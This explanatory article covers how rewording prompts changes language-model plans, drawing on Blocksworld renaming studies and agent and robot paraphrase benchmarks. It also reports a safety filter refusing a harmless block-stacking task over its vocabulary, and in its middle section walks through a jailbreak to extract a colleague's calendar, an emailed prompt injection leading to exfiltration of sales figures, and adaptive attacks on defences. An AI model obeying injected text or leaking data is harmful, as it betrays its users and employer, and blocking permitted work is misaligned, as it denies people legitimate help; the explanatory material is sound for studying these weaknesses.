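# How prompt wording changes the plans of language models, and how that sensitivity relates to jailbreaks, prompt injection and data theft

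## What does it mean for a plan to depend on wording?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce plans. A plan is a sequence of actions that a model proposes or carries out to reach a goal, such as solving a puzzle, operating office software, moving a robot arm or advising someone with a sore knee. People can phrase the same task in many ways, and the model's plan sometimes changes with the phrasing. Attackers also work by choosing words. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email or web page that a model will process. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) still considered this problem unsolved in *New prompt injection papers*.

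### From prompt to plan

A prompt is the input a language model responds to, and it often has more than one author. The company that builds an application writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for handling users' messages. Software then adds the user's message, and according to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, the model receives both "as a single command". If the application fetches an email or a web page, the software adds that text to the same input.

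Software cuts all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, adds it to the end and predicts again. The NCSC, the British government's cyber-security agency, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this process has no inherent line between instructions and data.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, with each token's probability proportional to exp(score / temperature). Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time. At 0.5 that rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. The same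 prompt can therefore lead to different plans on different runs, and a difference between the answers to two phrasings may be due to chance. Prompt sensitivity is only the part of that difference that exceeds the variation between repeated runs of a single wording.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then settled on the coffee. These steps also consist of tokens, and each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest.

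An agent is a language model that calls tools, reads the results and chooses further actions. A tool is ordinary software, such as a calendar program. To call it, the model writes a short structured text that names the tool and gives details such as a time, a room and a list of guests. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as doing this "with little to no human oversight". With so little oversight, a misreading can do more harm. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that most research on wording has looked at single-turn tasks, such as answering a question. But an agent that misreads an instruction can carry the mistake into everything it does next.

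### Four kinds of plan

Formal plans are the easiest to check. Researchers write the problem in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation for actions, starting states and goals that software can process. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses the example of a truck that has to take a package from Paris to London. One file defines the available actions, and another gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

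| Action | What must hold first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package | Package and truck are both in Paris | Package is in the truck and no longer on the ground in Paris |
| Drive to London | Truck is in Paris, and a route links the cities | Truck is in London and no longer in Paris |
| Unload the package | Package is in the truck, and the truck is in London | Package is on the ground in London |

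A program checks the plan step by step, testing each action's preconditions and then whether the goal holds at the end. If the plan puts driving before loading, it fails at the loading step because the truck has left Paris without the package. A plan with an unnecessary detour through Lille would pass, since Corrêa and colleagues accept valid plans of any length.

The same leniency applies in *PlanBench* (2022), by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, a set of planning tests that includes puzzles about stacking blocks. In one puzzle, the goal was to have the orange block on top of the red one. The reference solution took four steps and left the red block on the blue one. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, took six steps because it first moved the red block off the blue one and onto the table, where it stayed. The checker still recorded a success, because the goal did not specify what the red block should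 rest on.

Because the checker tests only the logic, researchers can also replace every meaningful name in a problem, such as "truck", with an unrelated word or a random string without changing the problem itself. This technique, called obfuscation, is close to the most extreme form of rewording possible.

A sequence of tool calls has no formal proof that the plan works, but it usually leaves a record to inspect. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) gives agents tools for scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, then uses a program to check the resulting records, not what the agent wrote along the way. For a flight, the program checks that the reservation is confirmed and has the right passenger's name.

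Robot commands often come from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into motor commands. The test is the physical result, such as whether the cup is on the shelf.

Plans written as prose advice are the hardest to compare. A travel itinerary or a recommendation to see a doctor changes nothing until somebody acts on it, so we have to compare what would happen if the reader followed the advice. "Go today" and "don't leave it until tomorrow" are the same plan, but "go if it gets worse" is a different one, however similar the surrounding paragraphs are.

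### One meeting, several wordings

In an invented example, Maria has an office assistant, an agent that can look up calendars and rooms, book meetings and handle her email. She wants an hour with her colleague Tom on Thursday. The meeting must end by noon and take place in the room with the video screen. Maria and Tom are both free at nine, eleven and noon. The screen room is free from eleven until one, so only eleven o'clock meets both constraints.

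Maria might write, "Book an hour with Tom on Thursday, ending by noon, in the room with the screen." The assistant checks Tom's calendar, then Maria's, then the room, and books eleven o'clock. If she instead writes, "I need the screen room for an hour with Tom on Thursday. We have to be done by noon," the assistant starts with the room, finds two free hours, checks them against both calendars, and books eleven o'clock. The steps differ but the booking is the same, so the change of plan is harmless.

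Now suppose she writes, "Could you get Tom and me an hour in the screen room on Thursday? Noon is the latest we can finish." The assistant treats noon as the latest time to start and books the room for twelve. This is a failure, because her first wording asked for the same thing and the assistant booked eleven.

All three messages are meaning-preserving rewordings of one another, with the same task, constraints and correct outcome. End-state equivalence is the standard that separates the harmless case from the failure. It counts two plans as the same if they leave the world in the same relevant state, even if their text or steps differ. A system has invariance if it gives equivalent outputs when its inputs differ only in ways that should not matter.

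Gupta puts the standard into symbols. Let S₀ be the state of the calendar at the start, and let v be a check that compares a final state with S₀ and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the original wording leads to the final state S and the reworded one to S′, the requirement is

v(S, S₀) = v(S′, S₀).

In Maria's case, v is 1 for a booking at eleven and 0 for one at twelve, so the equation does not hold for the third wording. But the equation would count two wordings as equivalent if one produced a booking at twelve and the other a booking at nine in a room without a screen, because v is 0 for both. The equation therefore makes sense only alongside a count of how often the agent succeeds.

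End-state checks can be too lenient in another way. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) discusses an agent that grants a refund the customer is entitled to, but without first looking up the facts that would justify it. Maria's assistant would do the same if it booked eleven without opening Tom's calendar and happened to be right, and its next guess might be wrong.

Deciding which rewordings preserve meaning also takes some care. Gupta's list includes synonyms, reordered constraints, split or merged instructions, added irrelevant detail and changed date formats. Most of these preserve meaning, but replacing a date with "tomorrow" does so only if the agent knows what day it is.

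Other changes look like rewording but alter what the model is asked to do. *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of agents facing impossible tasks, compared two prompts that offered the same seven actions, including escalating to a human and stopping. One prompt also told the agent to stop if the tests it had to satisfy were logically flawed. With that prompt, Anthropic's model Fable, which by default escalated and then stopped, moved towards stopping directly. It was correctly following a new rule.

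Vague requests are a separate matter. If Maria has two meetings with Tom this week and writes "move my meeting with Tom", the agent should ask which one she means. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested requests that fitted two pending steps equally well. An agent working from the plain transcript of the conversation booked something anyway in 31 of 111 cases. The study also reworded clear requests. A separate program that screened the agent's actions failed to match some of the new phrasings to the right step and blocked work that still needed doing. The agent itself interpreted the same phrasings correctly when given the plain transcript.

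### Rephrasing, jailbreak and injection

So far Maria has chosen the words, and she has not tried to deceive the assistant. If it books the wrong hour, the mistake inconveniences her and Tom, but nobody intended it.

Suppose instead that the company forbids the assistant to reveal colleagues' private appointments, and Maria wants to see Tom's. The assistant refuses her first request, so she keeps rewording it until one version works. That version is a jailbreak, an input that a user writes to get a model to do what its safety training or rules forbid. Maria chooses the words and gets what she wanted, while Tom and the employer are harmed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking in agents, concludes that an agent's final response can be safe even when the planning, memory or tool use behind it is compromised. For example, the assistant could decline to describe Tom's afternoon after copying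 his calendar into a shared file.

In a prompt injection, the words come from someone other than the user. Suppose Maria asks the assistant to find Tom's last email about the meeting. While searching, it opens an outsider's email containing a request for the assistant to send the latest sales figures to an outside address. If the assistant complies, it has followed instructions placed in material it was processing, against Maria's wishes. The injection is indirect because the instructions arrived in an email rather than from Maria. The sales figures are restricted data, which the assistant can access but the recipient is not entitled to see, and sending them out is exfiltration. Maria and her employer are the victims. The severity of the harm depends on what the assistant can access and where it can send data.

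Willison, who popularised the term prompt injection, argued in March 2024 that people should stop using it for jailbreaks. He said a jailbreak attacks the safety filters built into a model, while an injection attacks an application that joins trusted instructions to untrusted text. He conceded that the two overlap considerably, since many applications keep their safety rules in the system prompt, where a user's message can override them. His definition would make that an injection, though people often call it a jailbreak. Most such cases can be classified by asking who supplied the words and whom they harm. A user who persuades the assistant to break the application developer's rules is jailbreaking it, wherever the rules are stored.

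The usual measure for both kinds of attack is the attack success rate. It can mean the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, or the share of targets against which at least one attempt succeeds within a stated number of tries, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose each malicious email has a one-in-ten chance of redirecting an assistant like Maria's. The rate per attempt is 10%, but if many such assistants each receive ten emails, with independent chances, about 65% of them will be redirected at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The rate also depends on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning that the attacker adjusts it to the defence. Willison reports that Nasr, Carlini and twelve co-authors tested twelve published defences, and that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the twelve had originally been reported to have attack success rates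 near zero.

Sensitivity to wording, jailbreaks and prompt injection are arguably one weakness. Whether Maria rephrases a request, cajoles the assistant or falls victim to a stranger's email, the assistant's actions change because of text that should not have affected them. Some attacks also depend on phrasing in the same way that ordinary requests do. Willison describes work by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who restyled attack text so that it looked less like the format a model expects in a particular role, such as the user's. The versions had the same meaning to a human reader, but average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

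But an injection doesn't require skillful wording. Willison recounts a 2024 case in which a chatbot that searched software documentation for its answers began to talk like a gerbil because the documentation included a sample command asking for a gerbil. Nobody had chosen that wording to get past a safeguard. The model followed an instruction it should have ignored, and it might well have followed a paraphrase too. If a single weakness explains sensitivity to rewording, jailbreaks and injection, models that behave consistently when users innocently reword a request should also be harder to jailbreak and to redirect, and a remedy for one problem should help with the others. If there are several weaknesses, an assistant could book eleven o'clock however Maria phrases her request and still send the sales figures to a stranger who asks plainly.

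## Do models plan from the problem or from familiar words?

In a PDDL problem, names such as "truck" and "drive" help human readers, but a conventional planning program treats them as arbitrary labels and searches through the actions the rules allow. A language model could also work from the rules, or it could produce a correct plan by repeating a familiar sequence, since its training text includes many descriptions of people loading and driving trucks. Obfuscating the names is a rough way to tell which is happening, because familiarity with trucks no longer helps once the names are gone.

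The test is older than language models. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), Drew McDermott included problems with disguised names in the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs could handle any subject.

### Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld

Most renaming experiments use Blocksworld, a puzzle that planning researchers have used for decades. Blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a hand has to rearrange them. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The four actions are picking a block up from the table, putting it down on the table, unstacking it from another block and stacking it on another block.

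Mystery Blocksworld keeps the logic of Blocksworld but replaces its words with misleading ones. Picking up becomes "Attack", unstacking becomes "Feast", "the hand is empty" becomes "Harmony", and a block that is on top of another becomes an object that "craves" another. The prompt still explains exactly when each action is possible and what it changes. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) prints the same problem in both versions. A blue block (b) sits on an orange block (c), and the goal is to have the orange one on top.

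| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack the blue block from the orange block | Feast object b from object c |
| 2 | Put down the blue block | Succumb object b |
| 3 | Pick up the orange block | Attack object c |
| 4 | Stack the orange block on the blue block | Overcome object c from object b |

Another version replaces the names with random strings of letters and digits, which have no meaning to mislead anyone.

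### Early results, from GPT-3 to o1

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each. Given English descriptions and no solved example, it solved 210 with the ordinary names, one with the misleading names and none with random names. With a solved example in the prompt, it still solved only 26 with the misleading names and 12 with random names. In the same study, 39 of 50 people solved a problem with ordinary names. The study did not test people on renamed problems, so it doesn't show how much their success depended on knowing what a block is.

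Feedback helped GPT-4 much less on the Mystery problems than on the ordinary ones. The researchers took 50 problems from each version that GPT-4 had failed and had a checking program point out its errors for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of the ordinary problems but only five of the Mystery ones. The researchers concluded that its apparent planning was probably pattern matching, since real reasoning should still work when the names change.

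An earlier version of the same paper contains a test much closer to ordinary rewording. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) showed a model a problem with its correct plan, then posed the same problem with the goal restated, so the model only had to repeat the plan. When the restatement only reordered the parts of the goal, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave a correct plan in 460 of 600 cases, and a version of it trained to follow instructions did so in 467. BLOOM, an open model, was correct in 21 of 100. When the example gave only part of the final arrangement and the new problem gave all of it, GPT-3 succeeded in just 122 of 600 cases, although the plan in the prompt was still correct.

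Some of these failures may have been copying errors. The main results include no run in which the goal was repeated word for word, so copying errors can't be separated from the other failures. Still, a model that is shown the answer and then fails to reproduce it when the list is reordered can't understand the problem very well.

The first large change came in September 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Valmeekam and colleagues tested a preview version on the same 600 problems. It solved 97.8% with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names (the Mystery version) and 37.3% with random strings. No earlier model in their comparison had reached 5% on the Mystery version, though the best, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems.

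They had also given GPT-4 a key that translated each Mystery term back into its equivalent in the blocks problem. Language models are good at translation, so a model that could combine translation with planning should have decoded the problem, solved it in the familiar form and encoded the answer. GPT-4 would then have scored close to its ordinary 35% or so, but it scored 10%.

The preview of o1 was slower and less accurate when the names were random. It took an average of 111 seconds over a problem with random names, compared with 40 seconds over an ordinary one. It also wrongly classified 11.5% of the solvable random-name problems as impossible, which it never did with ordinary names. Even with ordinary names, it solved under a quarter of 110 larger Blocksworld problems with solutions of at least 20 steps.

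Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because a safety filter stopped its answer. It had solved up to 143 of the 600 ordinary problems. The paper's appendix records the reason as "safety" and the probability of dangerous content as medium, although the task was still to stack blocks. The trigger was probably the vocabulary, which includes "attack", "pain" and "succumb", but the researchers did not swap the words one by one to check. This is roughly the reverse of a jailbreak, because a change of wording made a harmless request look dangerous.

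### 360 new tasks

The conclusion that language models can't plan without familiar words no longer holds for later models. The best evidence comes from a study by Corrêa and colleagues, which also fixes several problems with the earlier tests. The 600 Blocksworld problems in those tests had been public for years and could have been in a model's training data, so the researchers generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Besides Blocksworld, the domains include delivering packages (Transport), running a lift (Miconic), pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban) and making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack). The new tasks are also much harder, with up to 477 blocks and solutions that can need more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in the old problems.

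Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had no tools and one attempt per task. A program called VAL checked every plan. The researchers then replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings and ran the tasks again.

Three classical planners served as a comparison. These programs search for a plan using only the formal rules, so renaming makes no difference to them. With half an hour per task, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, both winners at the 2023 competition, solved 234 and 227 tasks. LAMA, the usual baseline in this research, solved 204.

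| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every classical planner when tasks used ordinary names and nearly matched the best planner when they didn't. A model that relied mainly on familiar words could not do that. But every model in the table did worse without ordinary names, and the size of the drop didn't simply depend on the model's ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved far fewer tasks with ordinary names than GPT-5 did, but its score fell by a much smaller proportion without them.

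Each model attempted each task only once, so the study didn't measure how much scores vary between runs of the same wording. Some of the results look noisy. Without the names, Gemini 3 Pro did better on Blocksworld (39 tasks against 35) and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on Transport (34 against 30). Gemini 3.1 Pro's net loss of 14 tasks is therefore hard to interpret. The losses for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are less likely to be chance, because both models did worse in all eight domains.

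The reasoning displayed in Gemini's interface shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the puzzle in the renamed tasks. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile (painting floor tiles), Sokoban and Transport from their structure. Sokoban, for example, is still recognisable as a grid with things to push. In those domains, the model may have drawn on what it learned about the puzzle in training, even with every name changed.

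With meaningless names, the model still solved nearly as many tasks as before in the domains it never identified, which were Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers (planetary exploration) and Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts). Adding up the results by domain shows that the number of solved tasks fell by seven in each group, from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised domains and from 104 to 97 in the recognised ones. The groups aren't evenly matched, since Childsnack and Spanner involve repetitive sequences that suit language models particularly well. Even so, remembering a famous puzzle can't fully explain how the model solved 134 tasks in domains it didn't identify.

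Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Some of the remaining gap may come from reaching that limit.

### Renaming is harsher than rephrasing

Renaming preserves meaning in the formal sense, but users don't rename things this way. Maria might write "the screen room" in one message and "the room with the screen" in the next, but she won't refer to it by 16 random characters. A synonym keeps the original word's helpful associations, while a random string removes them and a word like "Feast" supplies the wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1's 41% loss therefore shows how much it gained from meaningful names, not how often it would fail after an ordinary paraphrase.

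Part of the loss may come from copying errors rather than from changes in meaning. GPT-4 and o1 both scored lower with random strings than with the Mystery vocabulary, even though misleading words might be expected to do more damage than meaningless ones. Long strings are hard to copy and easy to confuse, and a plan with hundreds of steps has to repeat them correctly every time. The comparison is less exact for o1, because its random-string test also used a new prompt format.

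A good score on renamed problems doesn't guarantee that a model copes with everyday rephrasing either. PDDL states every precondition explicitly, whatever its name, so the model has nothing to interpret. When Maria's assistant booked the room for noon, it had misread her deadline before it started planning, and renaming a formal problem would never reveal that kind of mistake. Presentation also seemed to matter for GPT-4, whose score fell from 210 to 106 when Valmeekam and colleagues gave it the ordinary Blocksworld problems in PDDL instead of English, with every name still meaningful.

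### One sentence that changes the task

Models can also fail after a small change to the prompt because the change calls for a different plan. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one manually written sentence to each of 100 Blocksworld problems. In one example, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is to reverse the stack, which takes four steps. If the prompt adds that anyone who moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards, the plan needs six steps. If it instead adds that no stack may be more than one block high, no plan can reach the goal.

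The extra sentence cut success by roughly half for most of the models tested. Because the sentence changes the constraints, and therefore the correct plan, the drop reflects a failure to find the new plan rather than extreme sensitivity to wording. A model that gave the same plan with and without the sentence would often be wrong.

Huang and colleagues also ran the problems with nonsense names, so the two kinds of change can be compared on the same models. The table gives the percentage of correct plans when the models planned directly, without translating the task for a solver.

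| Model | Original | Renamed | Extra sentence | Renamed, with extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98 | 88 | 59 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking mode) | 92 | 33 | 48 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 24 | 54 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 10 | 28 | 4 |

The extra sentence lowers DeepSeek-R1's score by 37 points and Gemini-3-Flash's by 39. Renaming lowers one model's score by 67 points but the other's by only 10. So the two tests measure different things, and a single figure for "robustness" would hide that difference.

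On the original problems, Gemini-3-Flash scores almost as well without the familiar names. When a problem has an unusual constraint, removing the names lowers its score by 34 points, from 59 to 25. Gemini-3-Flash, like Gemini 3.1 Pro, may be able to recognise plain Blocksworld without its vocabulary and use a known method that fails when a rule is added. Whatever the cause, a small loss from renaming on a standard puzzle can understate how much a model depends on familiar words in less standard tasks. The exact figures are uncertain because the model attempted each of the 100 problems only once, but a 34-point gap is too large to dismiss.

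### Are there two planning abilities?

The question in this section's title may wrongly treat planning as one ability that a model either has or imitates. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that there are two. Operational reasoning means judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change, for example seeing that the hand in Blocksworld can't lift a covered block. Structural enumeration means working out what could ever be reached from the current state and what every successful plan must pass through, for example seeing that no sequence of moves can produce a certain arrangement of blocks.

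They gave open models from three families 1,040 questions about planning problems and fitted statistical models of the kind that exam boards use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. In the version that best balanced fit and simplicity, the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of success is 27%, and perfecting the stronger ability raises it only to 30%.

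Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but did little for structural enumeration. The researchers tested this interpretation by supplying the missing enumeration. On questions about which facts could ever become true, Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 70.0% when given a complete list of what was reachable. When asked to write its own program to produce such a list, it answered only 35.4% correctly, mostly because the programs encoded or searched the problem incorrectly.

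This study did not rename anything, so its evidence about familiar words is indirect, but it suggests that names might help most with seeing the overall route. Someone who knows what a stack of blocks is can see that the bottom block can't be moved until the others are, without exploring any sequences of moves. A model could follow unfamiliar rules accurately one step at a time and still depend on familiar words to see the route as a whole. This is a guess, but it would fit Gemini-3-Flash's results. It is also unclear whether the structural weakness extends to the strongest systems. The study covered models of up to 27 billion parameters and none of the leading proprietary ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's valid plans of more than 200 steps are hard to explain without some ability to look ahead.

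### Models from mid-2026

Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal have since revised *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) with runs from June to September 2026 on eight models, including OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They kept the ordinary names but varied the prompt. Across all models and domains, 58% of plans were valid when the prompt was in PDDL with one solved example, and 16% when it was in English with no example.

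That result probably overstates the effect of presentation. On the harder of two Blocksworld sets, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90% of the problems in PDDL, and also 90% in English when the prompt had it track the state of the blocks after each step. With the two simpler English prompts it solved none, and the average across all eight models also rounded to zero. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 solved every problem in the easier set, which has three blocks, with the same kinds of English prompt, and GPT-4 had solved about a third of similar problems in English three years earlier. A fault in the software that converted English answers into formal plans seems much more likely than eight models losing the same ability at once.

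Armony and colleagues found no clear evidence that the models worked out their plans logically or kept track of the state. One reason they give is that 58% of the invalid plans broke the rules at the first action, but a conversion fault could also produce that pattern. About a third of the 16,000 planned runs yielded no usable plan, and the researchers excluded those from the averages. Every problem kept its ordinary names, so the study doesn't show how well these newer models would handle Mystery Blocksworld.

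## How often does rewording a request make an agent or robot fail?

Researchers study everyday rewording, as opposed to obfuscation, by writing several versions of a request, having an agent or robot attempt each one, and checking the result. In these studies, rewording has lowered success rates by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points, depending largely on which words change and how the model learned the task.

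### Twenty office tasks

ReliabilityBench, Gupta's test, comes closest to Maria's situation. It has 20 tasks, five in each of four areas, and a program checks the final records. In one task, the agent has to book Bob the cheaper of two flights from London to Paris.

Gupta reworded the tasks at two levels. The light level used synonyms, different date formats and a different order of constraints. The medium level added paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections in the middle of the task. Gupta tested every version on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each model in two kinds of agent program. ReAct alternates written reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion also reviews its failures. Gupta ran each combination twice with working tools and twice with tools that sometimes failed.

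Repeated runs allow a stricter measure than average success. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If every run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = pᵏ.

If each run succeeds or fails independently, an agent with a 90% success rate will complete eight runs in a row only 43% of the time. But if the agent always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, its average pass^k (the chance that all k runs of a task succeed) stays at 90% however large k is. Pass^k therefore helps to distinguish an agent that fails unpredictably from one that always fails the same tasks, though Gupta only went up to k = 2.

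Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% at the medium level of rewording. GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Gemini's percentages match 155 and 141 successes out of 160 runs, so its 8.8-point drop means that failures rose from 5 to 19, nearly four times as many.

The evidence behind those numbers is thin, though. Each task accounts for eight of the 160 runs, so two tasks that failed every time could produce all 14 extra failures. Some of the published figures also don't fit the design. The ReAct agent's score on travel tasks with working tools is 87.5%, but no whole number of successes in 30 runs gives that percentage.

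The medium level also mixes several changes. If Maria writes "book ten o'clock, sorry, eleven", her assistant has to discard one instruction as well as understand another, which is arguably harder. Gupta's paper is also inconsistent about the levels. One passage puts paraphrases and corrections at a heavier level that Gupta never ran, but the description of the experiment puts them at the medium level. The 8.8 points are better read as the effect of messier requests in general, since paraphrase alone could account for much less. Both models are also now old.

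### A robot arm that learned from templates

An earlier robot experiment found larger losses. Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, tested VIMA, a model that learned to control a simulated robot arm by imitating demonstrations. Its instructions, such as "Put the red swirl block into the purple container," follow a fixed pattern and use a small vocabulary.

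The researchers used a language model to reword the instructions in four ways: restructuring the sentence, lengthening it to more than 50 words, replacing the adjectives and replacing the nouns. They tested each type of rewording on four tasks, with 150 scenes per task. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

| Wording | Put an object in a container | Find objects by texture | Sweep objects up to a line | Visit containers in order, then return |
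|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 48.0 |
| Restructured | 76.7 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 16.0 |
| Lengthened | 66.0 | 95.3 | 88.7 | 8.7 |
| New adjectives | 66.7 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 10.7 |
| New nouns | 66.7 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 8.7 |

The average loss was 19.4 percentage points. Restructuring caused an average loss of 15 points and the other three kinds of rewording caused losses of 20 or 21, so no single kind was clearly the worst. The size of the loss depended far more on the task than on the type of rewording.

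Many of the rewordings did not preserve the meaning. In one printed example, the version with new nouns describes a red block with a swirl on it as a "vibrant crimson whirligig structure", which few people would recognise. It also changes the colour words, which it was supposed to keep. The version with new adjectives adds a swirling design to the purple container, so a robot that looked for a container with swirls would be following its instructions.

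Wu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge whether each rewording kept the same information. On the container task, restructured instructions scored 0.79 out of 1, but those with new adjectives scored 0.13 and those with new nouns 0.09. On the task with an ordered sequence, even restructured instructions scored 0.06, and the researchers note that rewordings of this task tended to leave out steps. That task also has the largest losses in the table. Without it, the average loss is about 13 points.

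The most convincing result is the 22-point loss from restructuring on the container task, because most of those instructions kept their meaning. In one failure, the original instruction asked for a "green and blue stripe letter R" and the reworded one asked for the letter R "with green and blue stripes". The arm picked up the wrong object and put it in the wrong place.

The researchers also chose, from the four rewordings, one that hurt performance a lot while staying close to the original. Success on the container task then fell to 50%, lower than with any single kind of rewording. Someone who searches for a bad wording can evidently cause more failures than a user who happens upon one.

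Rotating VIMA's camera image by no more than two degrees also cut success on the container task from 98.7% to 13.3%. When a GPT-based program translated reworded instructions back into the original style, success returned to between 86% and 92%. Both results suggest that VIMA had learned to handle a narrow range of inputs, and that many of its failures came from inputs outside that range.

### Asking for a novel when the label is "book"

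A newer test separates the kinds of rewording much more clearly. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which an agent reads what is in front of it and chooses an action. The researchers reworded each of 226 instructions, such as one to put a book in a side table, in 29 ways. Some rewordings changed only how the request was made, some added a word to the object's name ("hardcover book") and some replaced the name ("novel"). The rest combined these changes.

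Three people checked whether a sample of 328 rewordings kept the original meaning. After the researchers settled disagreements, 319 (97.3%) counted as doing so. The exceptions included "love apple" for tomato and "cackleberry" for egg, which stayed in the test because they are rare but real synonyms.

Every model that started with a reasonable score did worse. The relative decline was 21% to 46% for models that worked from a prompt alone and 32% to 52% for those with extra training. That training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to success. The table shows success rates for two of the agents with extra training and two larger models without it. The last two columns include instructions that also reworded the request.

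| Model | Original | Only the request reworded | Word added to object names | Object names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B (trained on the chores) | 95.8 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
| StraTA-7B (trained on the chores) | 92.1 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.1 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 31.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.7 | 76.5 | 72.0 | 44.2 |

Replacing object names with synonyms causes nearly all of the drop in success. Ten of the 29 kinds of rewording do this. GiGPO-7B's average success rate is 61.8% across all 29, and would be about 88% without those ten. Any overall measure of the effect of paraphrase therefore depends heavily on how many object synonyms the testers include.

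Training on the original instructions produced the highest scores but also the biggest drops when the instructions were reworded. GiGPO-7B beats Qwen3-14B by almost 14 points with the original wording, but by less than two points across the reworded instructions.

After training, the 7-billion-parameter models could still usually match a synonym to the right object. Given a full list of the simulation's labels, they chose the correct one nearly 80% of the time. During the chores, though, they often left the object where it was. They took the target in more than 90% of the steps at which it was in view when the request used the original name, but in between 20% and 56% when it used a synonym.

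An agent looking for a novel has some reason to hesitate when it has seen a book, because a drawer it hasn't opened could contain something labelled "novel". The researchers wrote a small program that estimates how likely a better match is to turn up and then replaces the synonym with the label the agent has seen. It raised GiGPO-7B's score on synonyms from 12.1% to 57.6% with no further training.

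Performance also dropped when a request was phrased as a question ("is the book in the sidetable yet?") or as a hint that a book was missing. People often make requests this way, but answering the question literally would be somewhat reasonable.

The pattern held in a second simulation, ScienceWorld, with smaller losses. Four trained agents scored 50.9 on average with the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 when only the request changed, and 29.9 when synonyms replaced the object names. The models in both simulations had at most 24 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the largest systems.

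### Wording that developers choose

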